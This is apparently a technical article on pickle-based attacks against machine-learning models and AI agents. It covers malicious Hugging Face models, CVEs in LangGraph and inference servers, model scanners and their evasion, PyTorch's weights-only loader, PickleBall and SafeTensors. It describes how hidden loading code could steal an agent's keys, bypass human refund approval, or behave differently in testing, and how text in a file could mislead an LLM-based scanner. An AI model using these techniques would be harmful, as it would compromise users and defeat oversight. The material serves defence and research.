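In *Never a dill moment*, Trail of Bits pickled a short list and added an instruction to print "Hello World!" When they loaded the modified pickle, Python printed the greeting and then returned the list unchanged. The pickle machine returns only the object on top of the stack when it reaches STOP, so an earlier function call can run without changing the result.

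A classifier altered in this way would sort emails as well as before, so the shop could test it on thousands of old emails and not discover the hidden code. Loading the file for the test would also run that code. Even a file that fails to load may have run code, because the machine executes opcodes as it reads them and can run those at the beginning before it reaches damage near the end.

The code can also change the model. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes an attack that alters the model as it loads to harm the people who use it, but leaves the targeted company's computers alone. Trail of Bits' earlier article notes that such changes could depend on the time of day or the computer's name. The shop might then test an accurate classifier on a developer's laptop and get a manipulated one in production, even though the model file has the same digest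 on both machines.

Code that runs during loading has the permissions of the process that loads the file, just as an imported package does. The support agent loads the classifier in its main process, so the code could read the agent's configuration files and the model providers' keys, and query the order database. It could send this data to an outside server unless the shop restricts outgoing connections. It could also start a background process that keeps running after the model has loaded.

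Safeguards around the language model don't stop code in the classifier file. For example, a person may have to approve every refund above a certain amount before the agent's refund tool runs. The code could bypass that approval by contacting the refund system directly with the agent's credentials, unless the refund system itself enforces the limit.

One way to reduce the damage is to run the classifier in its own container, with no keys and no outgoing connections. The agent would send it the text of an email and get back a label. Hidden code would still run there and could falsify the labels, but it would have little to steal and nowhere to send it.

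### From an old warning to malicious models

Python's developers have known about the problem for more than twenty years. Early versions of pickle checked whether a callable had been marked as safe before calling it, but the developers removed these checks in Python 2.3, released in 2003. According to comments in Android's copy of pickletools, nobody had done enough security analysis to justify "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted people. The Python 3.1 manual already had a warning box about this, and today's warning begins, "The pickle module is not secure."

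Security researchers demonstrated pickle flaws in web applications, a peer-to-peer program, a security product and other targets at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2011, according to SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011). None of the targets was a machine-learning model. The researchers also released a tool that converts Python-like statements into opcodes.

Trail of Bits applied the idea to models ten years later and published Fickling, a tool that can show what a pickle would do without running it. The company had reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. They replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for making sure a model came from a trustworthy source. That is hard to do when a useful model is published under an unfamiliar user name.

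Malicious models then began to appear on Hugging Face. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports about 100 models with harmful code. One of them, a PyTorch model from a new account, opened a remote shell when loaded, which would let whoever controlled the server at the other end run commands on the victim's computer. JFrog connected to the server from an isolated decoy machine to see what the attacker would do, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later.

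JFrog says the count of 100 includes only real, harmful payloads, but it also says in the same article that most "malicious" payloads on the site were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that code would run, for instance by opening a calculator. The remote shell may also have been a researcher's work, since the address belonged to a South Korean research network and a near-identical model carried a notice telling people not to download it. Still, users reported at least one related model as dangerous, and a victim's computer would have been open to intruders whatever the uploader's motives.

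In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two more such models, also containing remote shells. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report, according to the *nullifAI* entry in CNCF's catalogue of supply-chain attacks. Kellas and colleagues write that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, and that researchers have also found some that steal credentials.

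### Saved agent state and caches

An agent also deserializes data other than model weights. If the support agent restarts while a customer is waiting for a refund, it must recover what the customer wrote and which steps it has completed. LangGraph, an agent framework from the makers of LangChain, saves this state in records called checkpoints and rebuilds the Python objects from them when the agent resumes.

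In November 2025, LangGraph's maintainers fixed a flaw in the component it uses by default to save and load checkpoints. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), checkpoints saved in the component's "json" mode could run arbitrary Python code when loaded. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get the application to save harmful content in that mode. Version 3.0.0 of the package langgraph-checkpoint no longer rebuilds custom objects from such checkpoints.

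Python's documentation suggests JSON as a safer alternative to pickle, and loading plain JSON does not run code. LangGraph had added a way to restore custom objects from JSON, which brought back the danger. CVE-2025-68664, the langchain-core flaw, came from a similar feature.

The same thing happened with msgpack, a compact binary format. LangGraph could unsafely rebuild Python objects from msgpack checkpoints, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026). GCVE's *GHSA-g48c-2wqr-h844* (2026) lists langgraph 1.0.10 as the first fixed version. A team choosing a format should therefore check whether the stored data can determine which classes and functions the loader uses, rather than rely on the format's name.

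LangGraph's cache stores the result of a step so that the agent doesn't have to repeat it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026), LangGraph normally wrote cached values in msgpack but could fall back on pickle for values that msgpack couldn't represent. Anyone who could change a pickled entry could run code inside the agent's process the next time it read the cache. Version 4.0.0 of langgraph-checkpoint fixes this.

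The flaw has a medium severity score of 6.6, which seems fair. Caching is off by default, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026) notes that an attacker first needs write access to the cache, for example through a storage volume that several programs share. The msgpack flaw likewise requires write access to the stored checkpoints. But these flaws let an attacker with that access take control of an agent that can issue refunds, which is normally a much greater privilege than write access to a cache. The shop should protect the agent's stored state about as carefully as its code.

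All three flaws have advisories, so an ordinary dependency scanner can find them. A team that fixed the first one in November 2025 still had two more upgrades to make by March 2026.

### Messages between inference servers

An inference server is a program that runs a language model and answers requests. Large models need several processes, often on different machines, and these processes send each other Python objects over the network. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025), from the security company Oligo, describes how the same mistake spread through many of these servers.

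The mistake involves ZeroMQ, a popular messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack used this function on a network connection that didn't authenticate senders. Anyone who could reach the connection could make the server run code by sending it a pickle. The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Some of the projects had copied it from one another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM".

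An advisory for the flaw in vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) doesn't match a server that contains the same copied code under another name, so each project needed its own report and fix.

Meta fixed the problem by replacing pickle with JSON, and Modular replaced it with msgpack. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, so that the server can reject messages from anyone without the key. But if an attacker takes over one machine that has the key, the HMAC no longer protects the others.

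Lumelsky reports thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. The figure covers every use of ZeroMQ, though, and most of these connections may not involve unpickling.

When the article appeared in November 2025, SGLang's maintainers had made only incomplete fixes. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published two more flaws of the same type in SGLang. CVE-2026-3059 affects the part that generates images and other media, and CVE-2026-3060 affects a feature that spreads the processing of inputs over several machines. Both flaws arose because the server unpickled ZeroMQ messages without checking the sender. An attacker could exploit them only if the operator had turned on the affected feature and the attacker had network access to the right port. Version 0.5.10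 fixes both flaws.

The shop has to rely on its model provider to patch such servers. If the shop ran its own model with SGLang, it should list the server in the SBOM and close the server's internal ports to every machine that doesn't need them.

CERT/CC's notice also covers a non-network flaw in how SGLang's crash records are replayed (CVE-2026-3989). When SGLang crashes, it can save the requests it was handling as a pickle, and an engineer can replay them with a separate script to find the cause. The script loaded these files without any checks, so an attacker who could write to the folder of crash records, or persuade an engineer to open a file, could run code on the computer used for the investigation.

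## Scanning model files for malicious code

A model scanner checks a model file for code that would run when the file is loaded. Static scanners read the file's instructions without executing them. Dynamic scanners load the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record what it does. The shop could use either kind on the email classifier before the support agent first loads it.

### Static scanners

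A static scanner first finds the pickle, which for a PyTorch file means opening the ZIP archive and reading data.pkl. It then disassembles the pickle into opcodes, collects the names of the callables it would import, and compares them with a list. The list is either a denylist of callables that the scanner's developers consider dangerous, such as `eval`, which runs text as Python code, or an allowlist of permitted callables, in which case the scanner flags everything else.

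The small file that prints "hello" imports only the function `print`. A denylist would probably let it through because printing is harmless, but an allowlist for models would probably flag it because rebuilding a model's weights doesn't require `print`.

Static scanning is fast, and it is safe because it doesn't run any code in the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that three static scanners averaged 0.16 to 0.25 seconds per file on a laptop.

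Scanners raise false alarms mainly because a callable's name doesn't show how the file uses it. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but YOLO image-recognition models use it to rebuild an ordinary part of the network. A denylist that includes `getattr` flags these harmless models, and one that omits it may miss an attack.

Scanners miss malicious models for several reasons. Kellas and colleagues gave 84 malicious models to ModelScan, a denylist scanner, which failed to flag nine. Five of the nine used callables that weren't on the denylist, and three brought in more code during loading, which a scanner can't see by reading the file. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that denylists are inherently incomplete. A scanner may also fail to find the pickle, because machine-learning libraries accept several kinds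 of archive and the scanner's unpacking code doesn't always match theirs. In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun) tested ten scanners and reported a 63% evasion rate for one class of attack.

### picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling

picklescan is a small open-source tool that Hugging Face also uses. It accepts a local file, a folder, a web address or the name of a Hugging Face repository. In the example on its package page, PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the tool finds an import of `eval` and reports one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous "global", meaning an imported callable. The report doesn't show what `eval` would have run.

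ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, covers more formats, including two that the TensorFlow and Keras libraries use. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the tool reads a file byte by byte, looks for signatures of unsafe code, and rates the severity of each finding from low to critical. Protect AI recommends scanning a downloaded model before loading it, after any training, and again before deployment.

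Both tools return an exit code, a number that a build script can use to check the result of the scan. In both, 0 means the scan found nothing, 1 means it found something and 2 means it failed. ModelScan also returns 3 if it received no supported files. A script that stops only on 1 would let through every file the scanner couldn't read, so the shop's script should accept only 0.

Trail of Bits has added an allowlist of imports for machine-learning models to Fickling, its tool for inspecting pickle files. It built the list from the harmless imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that Fickling caught every malicious file in a test and passed 99% of the clean ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean ones, and it doesn't say whether the clean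 files were separate from the 3,000 used to build the list. Users can turn on the check with one line of code. Fickling then examines each import as a pickle file loads and stops at the first one that isn't on the list.

Qin and colleagues compared the three tools with DITTO, their own scanner, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Method | Files it could scan | False alarms | Misses | Seconds per file |
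|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| picklescan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | Allowlist, then a language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The error rates cover only the files that each tool could scan, which makes ModelScan look more effective than it was. It flagged 76 of the 92 malicious models, passed seven and failed to scan the other nine.

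The two tests of Fickling probably used different allowlists, which would explain why its 99.5% seems to conflict with Trail of Bits' result. Qin and colleagues describe a default allowlist that permits only a few of Python's built-in callables, so Fickling flags almost any real model. A team that tries Fickling should check which allowlist is active before judging the tool.

False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless files the testers choose. The 959 harmless files included 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe, and these accounted for more than half of ModelScan's false alarms.

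DITTO tries to judge how a file uses a callable. It imitates the pickle virtual machine, but records each import and call that isn't on its allowlist instead of running it. It then discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which decides whether they look like ordinary model loading. This is how it recognized that a YOLO model's use of `getattr` was harmless.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default DeepSeek model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The default model raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of them its verdict contradicted its reasoning. An attacker could also write text in the file to mislead the model. DITTO withstood the one such attempt that Qin and colleagues describe,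 but that is little evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

### Dynamic scanners

A dynamic scanner loads the model file in a sandbox, which needs the libraries that the model depends on. The scanner logs system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a network connection or start another program. It can therefore detect a harmful action even if the callable behind it is not on a denylist.

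Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli built a scanner, later known as ModelTracer, for *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024). It loads each file in a Docker container and records the Python functions and system calls that run. It then searches the records for suspicious activity, such as a network connection, a newly started program or a change to a file's permissions, and a researcher reviews whatever it finds.

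ModelTracer flagged 86 of 12,973 models from Hugging Face, and 14 of these were malicious. Nine opened a remote shell, three opened a web browser and printed a message, and two ran trivial commands. The other 72 were false alarms, all raised because the files opened a network socket on the local machine and closed it immediately, probably as a self-test.

Casey and colleagues also checked a random sample of 383 models by hand and found no malicious ones. The sample is too small to show that ModelTracer missed nothing. Even if 0.8% of the models (about 100) had been malicious, a sample of this size would contain none about 5% of the time.

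Kellas and colleagues later tested ModelTracer on their 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the malicious models, or 47.6%. It doesn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious, so it missed models that did their damage that way. Flagging all file access wouldn't work, because every model reads files when it loads. A better rule would have to distinguish access to the model's own files from access to the agent's keys.

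Dynamic scanning also takes more work. Each file has to load completely with the right library versions, and the sandbox has to contain whatever the file does. The log covers only one run, so code that triggers only on a certain date or computer may do nothing during the scan. The extra work is modest for a single classifier, and the shop could run both kinds of scanner, but this would be much harder for a hub with millions of files.

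### Flaws in picklescan

Scanners also have vulnerabilities. In September 2025, JFrog's researchers published CVE-2025-10155, a flaw in picklescan up to version 0.0.30, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025). JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes this flaw and two others in more detail. Each had a critical severity score of 9.3 and could let a malicious model pass the scan. Version 0.0.31 fixes CVE-2025-10155 and, according to GitLab, CVE-2025-10156.

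More flaws followed. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-10157* also lists CVE-2026-3490, which has the maximum score of 10.0 and affects versions before 1.0.4.

The shop probably runs picklescan on a build server instead of inside the agent's image, so its dependency scans should cover that server too. After upgrading picklescan, the shop should rescan the models it has already approved, since the version that cleared them had known gaps. Storing the scanner's version and the model file's digest with each result shows which files need another scan.

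### What Hugging Face users see

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. The open-source antivirus program ClamAV checks every file at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, but it doesn't detect pickle exploits. A separate scan extracts the imports from each pickle, and the site lists them beside the file and highlights suspicious ones, according to *Pickle Scanning*. The same page warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

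Three outside companies add their own results. Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model to check whether the code is harmful, because such code "is not always malicious" (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). Since October 2025 the site has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines. VirusTotal was adding support for picklescan and ModelScan at the time (VirusTotal, 2025), so two warnings on the same page may come from the same tool.

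Visitors to Hugging Face's test repository *unsafe-model* see a message above the file list that the model has one file "scanned as unsafe". The detected import, `exec`, which runs text as Python code, appears beside the file. The file is still in the repository more than two years after its upload.

A warning doesn't block downloads. Qin and colleagues found that one model labeled "unsafe" gets about 600,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, but the owner may reasonably believe the file is harmless. The site can also take down models that turn out to be malicious, as it did after ReversingLabs' report.

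The support agent would not receive the warning, because it downloads the classifier through a Python library rather than a web browser. In 2024, Protect AI found that the library gave no warning when a program loaded a flagged model. The shop therefore needs its own check in the script that fetches the model.

A missing label doesn't mean a file is safe either, because the scan may still be waiting or running, or may have failed. In popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle-based models without a valid scan result. They inspected these files and found nothing malicious.

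### Searches of the whole hub

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-documented search for malicious models. The researchers built a system called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They collected the descriptions of 760,999 models and analysed the 705,991 they could access.

MalHug disassembles each pickle, translates suspicious parts back into readable code, and traces how data moves through that code. For example, it can detect a program that reads system information and sends it to an outside server. It found 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle or related formats and 15 in Keras files. Some were harmless demonstrations, but others opened remote shells.

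The search also showed that a suspicious import is weak evidence of malicious code. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickled models, and none of those they examined was malicious. The other dangerous callables they list for pickles, including `eval` and `exec`, appeared only 78 times in total.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. A year earlier, Protect AI had reported 3,354 models with functions that could run arbitrary code, out of more than 400,000. The later count of flagged models is about 15 times as large, but this doesn't show that attacks became 15 times as common, because the hub had grown and the later scans covered more formats and kinds of problem.

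Guardian also flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code's purpose. Protect AI argues that attackers can make harmful code look innocent, so judging intent is unreliable. JFrog instead tries to separate harmful code from harmless code, so that users don't learn to ignore warnings. Protect AI's policy suits a company that can easily choose another model. On a public hub, however, it puts warnings on many models that are probably harmless, and only further analysis can show which are not.

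Qin and colleagues studied popular Hugging Face repositories containing 8,859 pickle-based models. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of these models "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" models and found them all harmless. The "unsafe" label may still be correct for some less popular models, since malicious models seldom become popular enough to enter such a sample.

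### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare. MalHug's 91 malicious models among 760,999 correspond to about 120 per million. Suppose that a scanner detects 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (both rates are only illustrative). Its results for a million files would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
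| Malicious | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,881 | 999,880 |
| Total | 10,107 | 989,893 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alerts that are real is

*108 ÷ (108 + 9,999) = 1.07%*

An alert is still informative, because it raises the probability that a file is malicious from about 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 94. Without an alert, the probability falls to about 1 in 82,000.

Better detection hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. If the scanner caught all 120 malicious files, the share would be 1.2%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% instead would raise it to 9.7%. At DITTO's measured rates of no misses and 0.7% false alarms, only 1.7% of alerts would be real.

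For half the alerts to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless file in 9,300. Current benchmarks are too small to show that a scanner meets this limit. DITTO with Gemini raised no false alarms on 959 harmless files, but a tester would need to see no false alarms on about 28,000 such files to be reasonably confident of so low a rate.

The figure of 120 per million is rough. Excluding the models that MalHug couldn't access and the repositories that contained no model raises it to about 160. The true number could be higher, because MalHug presumably missed some malicious models, or lower if harmless demonstrations don't count. Even at 1,200 per million, ten times the original figure, only about 10% of alerts would be real.

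### Blocking and human review

If a hub automatically blocked every flagged file in this example, it would remove 9,999 harmless files to stop 108 malicious ones. The owners of the harmless files would object. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of a model that rates the severity of software vulnerabilities already ask how to report a label that they are "pretty sure" is wrong. A warning with a way to appeal is a more reasonable default for a hub, which can then block a file once somebody has confirmed that it is malicious. Protect AI's public database of results, Insights DB, lets users dispute its rating of a model as safe, unsafe or suspicious, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*.

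Reviewing all 10,107 alerts by hand would take more than 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, and some would take longer. To confirm that one flagged language model with over a million downloads was harmless, Kellas and colleagues reviewed its operations and then read the source code of the library that had produced it.

A second automatic check can shorten the queue. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a check that examines the code in each flagged model to decide whether the alert is real. The company says its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms that other scanners raise on Hugging Face. If that rate held here and no real detections were lost, 400 false alerts would remain alongside the 108 real ones, so about one alert in five would be real. But the 96% is JFrog's own marketing figure, and it doesn't measure how many malicious files the second check wrongly clears.

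The shop, by contrast, loads only a few models, so it would rarely see an alert, and blocking a file would do it little harm. At the illustrative rates, it would block about 93 harmless files for each malicious one. Blocking is worthwhile if a successful attack would do more than 93 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked file. If an engineer needs half a day to replace a blocked classifier, the threshold is about 47 days of an engineer's work. Theft of the model providers' keys and the order database could easily cost the shop more than that.

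The shop should therefore block any file that a scanner flags or can't read, and let a named reviewer approve exceptions. The reviewer can ask the publisher why the model needs the flagged callable, compare the answer with the library's source code, and look for a version of the model that doesn't use pickle. The approval should apply only to the digest of the reviewed file, so a later upload under the same name goes through the scan again.

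## Loaders and file formats that restrict code execution

Even a good scanner can miss a malicious file, so organizations should also limit what a model file can do when an agent loads it. They can use a loader that permits only certain callables, choose a file format that contains no executable code, or load the file in an isolated process where hidden code can access little of value.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

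PyTorch 1.13 added a `weights_only` option to `torch.load`. With the option on, PyTorch reads the file with its own restricted unpickler, which looks up any callable the file names in an allowlist instead of importing it. The first allowlist, in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, contained simple Python types such as numbers, strings and dictionaries, plus tensors and a few related classes. These are enough to rebuild an ordinary state dict. If a file names `print`, loading stops with an error before `print` is called.

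The option was originally off by default. According to PyTorch, it has been on by default since version 2.6, unless the program passes its own pickle module. It applies only to torch.load, so a program that calls Python's pickle module directly is not protected.

Some harmless models need a callable that isn't on the allowlist. In the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, the model needed an array-rebuilding function from numpy, Python's main numerical library. The error message gave the user two options: turn weights_only off, which lets the file call anything, or use add_safe_globals to add only that function to the allowlist. The second option is much safer, but turning weights_only off means changing only one word, and according to the message it "will likely succeed".

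An engineer can use PyTorch to collect a file's unlisted callables in one step and review them together. The result may be incomplete, because PyTorch produces it without running the file and some types appear only during loading.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often models need other callables in the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that had pickle models but no SafeTensors version. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that used a callable the weights-only loader doesn't allow. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in March 2025. The models used only 36 different disallowed callables, many of them from large libraries such as numpy. That is few enough to review by hand, but each callable added to the allowlist gives attackers another function to misuse.

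Some libraries avoid the errors by turning the protection off. Models made with flair, a text-analysis library, use callables outside the allowlist, so flair's maintainers disabled weights_only in the library's loading function. This keeps existing models working, but a developer who calls that function gets no warning that the file can run any code.

The shop can override such libraries by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1 in the agent's container. A flair model would then fail to load, which is inconvenient but visible. Another variable, TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD, turns the protection off wherever the code doesn't set the option itself, so the shop should check that nobody has added it to the image.

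PyTorch recommends turning weights_only off for old files that contain a whole model object, but PyTorch's *Security Policy* for version 2.6 forbids doing so with an untrusted file. The shop can follow both if it saved the old file itself, but not if the file is a downloaded classifier.

### Flaws in the loader

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a model file could run commands even with weights_only turned on. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) describes this vulnerability, CVE-2025-32434, which version 2.6.0 fixes.

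The likely cause is TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's program along with its weights. *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, Conference Intel's summary of a 2025 Black Hat talk, reports that a separate part of PyTorch processed these files and that weights_only did not restrict it. Some projects that depended on PyTorch had pinned an old version, which left their users exposed long after the fix.

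A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, affects versions before 2.10.0 and has a severity score of 8.8. The loader didn't properly check some of a file's instructions or the declared size of its data, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026). A malicious file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The allowlist doesn't prevent this, because the attack exploits errors in the loader instead of calling a forbidden function. PyTorch warns that memory corruption may still be possible, and that the loader doesn't guard against denial of service, such as a file that uses up all the memory.

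The shop needs the right advisory to find this flaw. That OSV record covers a PyPI package named pytorch and lists only two old releases. People normally install torch, which has its own record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). A scanner that looked up pytorch would find nothing for torch 2.9. Linux packages need a separate check. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in Debian bookworm and trixie as vulnerable. Trixie's version is 2.6.0, which has the fix for the first flaw but not the second.

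Upgrading to 2.10.0 fixes both CVEs, but in July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues reported a bypass of the weights-only loader. The loader is still far safer than ordinary pickle, and the shop should use it for any pickle model it can't avoid. It shouldn't be the only protection for an agent that holds customer data and payment credentials.

### How PickleBall derives a policy

The weights-only loader starts with the same allowlist for every model. PickleBall, a system by Kellas and colleagues, instead derives an allowlist for each type of model from the source code of the library that creates it. A legitimate file should need only the callables that rebuild that type of model, and most of them appear in the library's code. The program that trained and saved the model would show more, but publishers rarely release it.

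The result is a policy with two lists, one of callables that a file may import and one of callables that it may also invoke. PickleBall builds the lists as follows:

1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes the next class from the queue. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, the callable that the method returns goes on both lists, and the types of that callable's arguments join the queue.
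3. If the class has no such method, the class itself goes on the import list only. Its subclasses and the types of its attributes join the queue.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the process always ends.

Suppose a library's Model class has one attribute, a Tensor, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall puts Model on the import list and Tensor in the queue. When PickleBall reaches Tensor, it puts the reading function on both lists. Nothing in the library's definition of a model leads to `eval`, so a file that calls `eval` violates the policy.

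PickleBall enforces the policy with a modified version of Python's pickle module. If a file imports an unlisted callable, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and continues loading. It raises a security error only if something later uses the placeholder. Models can therefore work despite gaps in the analysis. For example, 12 flair models contained leftover training information that the policy didn't cover, but they loaded and worked because nothing needed it. The placeholder remains after loading, so an attacker can't replace part of the model with a forbidden callable and wait for the agent to call it.

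The policies are still much broader than the models need. The flair models used 34 imports and six calls, while their policy allowed 1,186 imports and 62 calls. Keeping separate lists for imports and calls limits the risk, because most of the permitted names are classes that a file can import but not call as functions.

### How well PickleBall works

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on the same 252 harmless and 84 malicious models they gave to the scanners. The harmless models came from 16 libraries. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. For each harmless model, they loaded the file, ran one task and checked that the output was the same as after a normal load. The table compares PickleBall with the weights-only loader and the scanners ModelScan and ModelTracer.

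| Tool | Harmless models flagged or blocked | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 0 (0%) | 40 (47.6%) |
| Weights-only loader | 95 (37.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| PickleBall | 51 (20.2%) | 0 (0%) |

PickleBall therefore loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for the weights-only loader. Both loaders blocked every malicious model. Blocking a harmless model is more disruptive than a scanner's false alarm, because a person can overrule the alarm, whereas a blocked model doesn't work until somebody changes the policy.

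PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. The weights-only loader couldn't load any of their 95 models, and PickleBall loaded 46. For 11 other libraries, both loaded every model. PickleBall did worse on the remaining library, MeloTTS, because two MeloTTS models loaded another pickle during use, and the policy didn't cover that pickle. If the email classifier comes from one of the 11 libraries, the shop gains little from PickleBall.

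The two YOLO versions also account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mostly because their files use inconsistent names for the same callables. YOLO models make up a quarter of the harmless test set, which helps explain why the weights-only loader blocked 37.7% of the models in that set but had trouble with only 15.4% of the repositories in the larger sample.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is encouraging, but those models weren't designed to defeat it. An attacker who knows the policy could try to combine permitted callables in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack and left the question to future research.

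Deriving a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and the shop would need to repeat it only when the library changes. Enforcement made loading 2.62% slower on average. However, the researchers compared PickleBall with the Python version of pickle, which is slower than the C version that Python normally uses, so the slowdown in practice could be larger. Even a much larger slowdown would hardly matter, because the classifier loads only when the agent starts.

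The preparation PickleBall requires is a bigger obstacle. It needs the library's source code and the model's class in advance, and the researchers had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis tool could process it. They suggest library maintainers could publish a policy with each release, which would spare users this work. PickleBall also assumes the library is trustworthy, and it doesn't detect harmful changes to the model's weights.

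### SafeTensors

Hugging Face released SafeTensors in September 2022 as a format for weights alone. A file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that describes each tensor, and the raw numbers follow. A small part of the email classifier, which sorts messages into three levels of urgency, might have this header:

```json
{
  "classifier.weight": {
    "dtype": "F32", "shape": [3, 768],
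    "data_offsets": [0, 9216]
  },
  "classifier.bias": {
    "dtype": "F32", "shape": [3],
    "data_offsets": [9216, 9228]
  }
}
```

The first tensor has 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers of four bytes each, so it takes up the first 9,216 bytes of the data. The loader reads those bytes and arranges the numbers in three rows. No field can name a function to call, and the loader has no step that imports one. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the header can't exceed 100 MB, and a program can read individual tensors without loading the whole file.

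A SafeTensors file can't store a Python object, so the agent needs separate code that defines the classifier's structure. That code usually comes from an established library, but some repositories include their own, which can be malicious. The weights can also be harmful without running any code, for example if someone trained the classifier to mark certain emails as urgent.

Trail of Bits, the security company that makes Fickling, reviewed the SafeTensors library in March 2023. Its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) highlights one significant flaw. The library didn't properly check the header against the size of the data, so anyone could append extra data to a valid file. An attacker could make a file that was valid in two formats and that two programs would read as different models. This could undermine a check of the model, but the extra data wouldn't run when the SafeTensors library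 loaded the file. The library now rejects files with data that the header doesn't account for. Kellas and colleagues mention independent audits, but both of their references are to this review.

SafeTensors is now the default format on Hugging Face. The project joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team on using it inside PyTorch.

### Old pickle copies and conversion

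Pickle was still common in March 2025. The 44.9% share that Kellas and colleagues found covers repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded offered only pickle. The share may have changed since then, because Hugging Face has grown quickly. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026, up from about 1.8 million in July 2025. Publishers still use pickle, though. Qin and colleagues found hundreds of pickle models in popular repositories created after June 2025.

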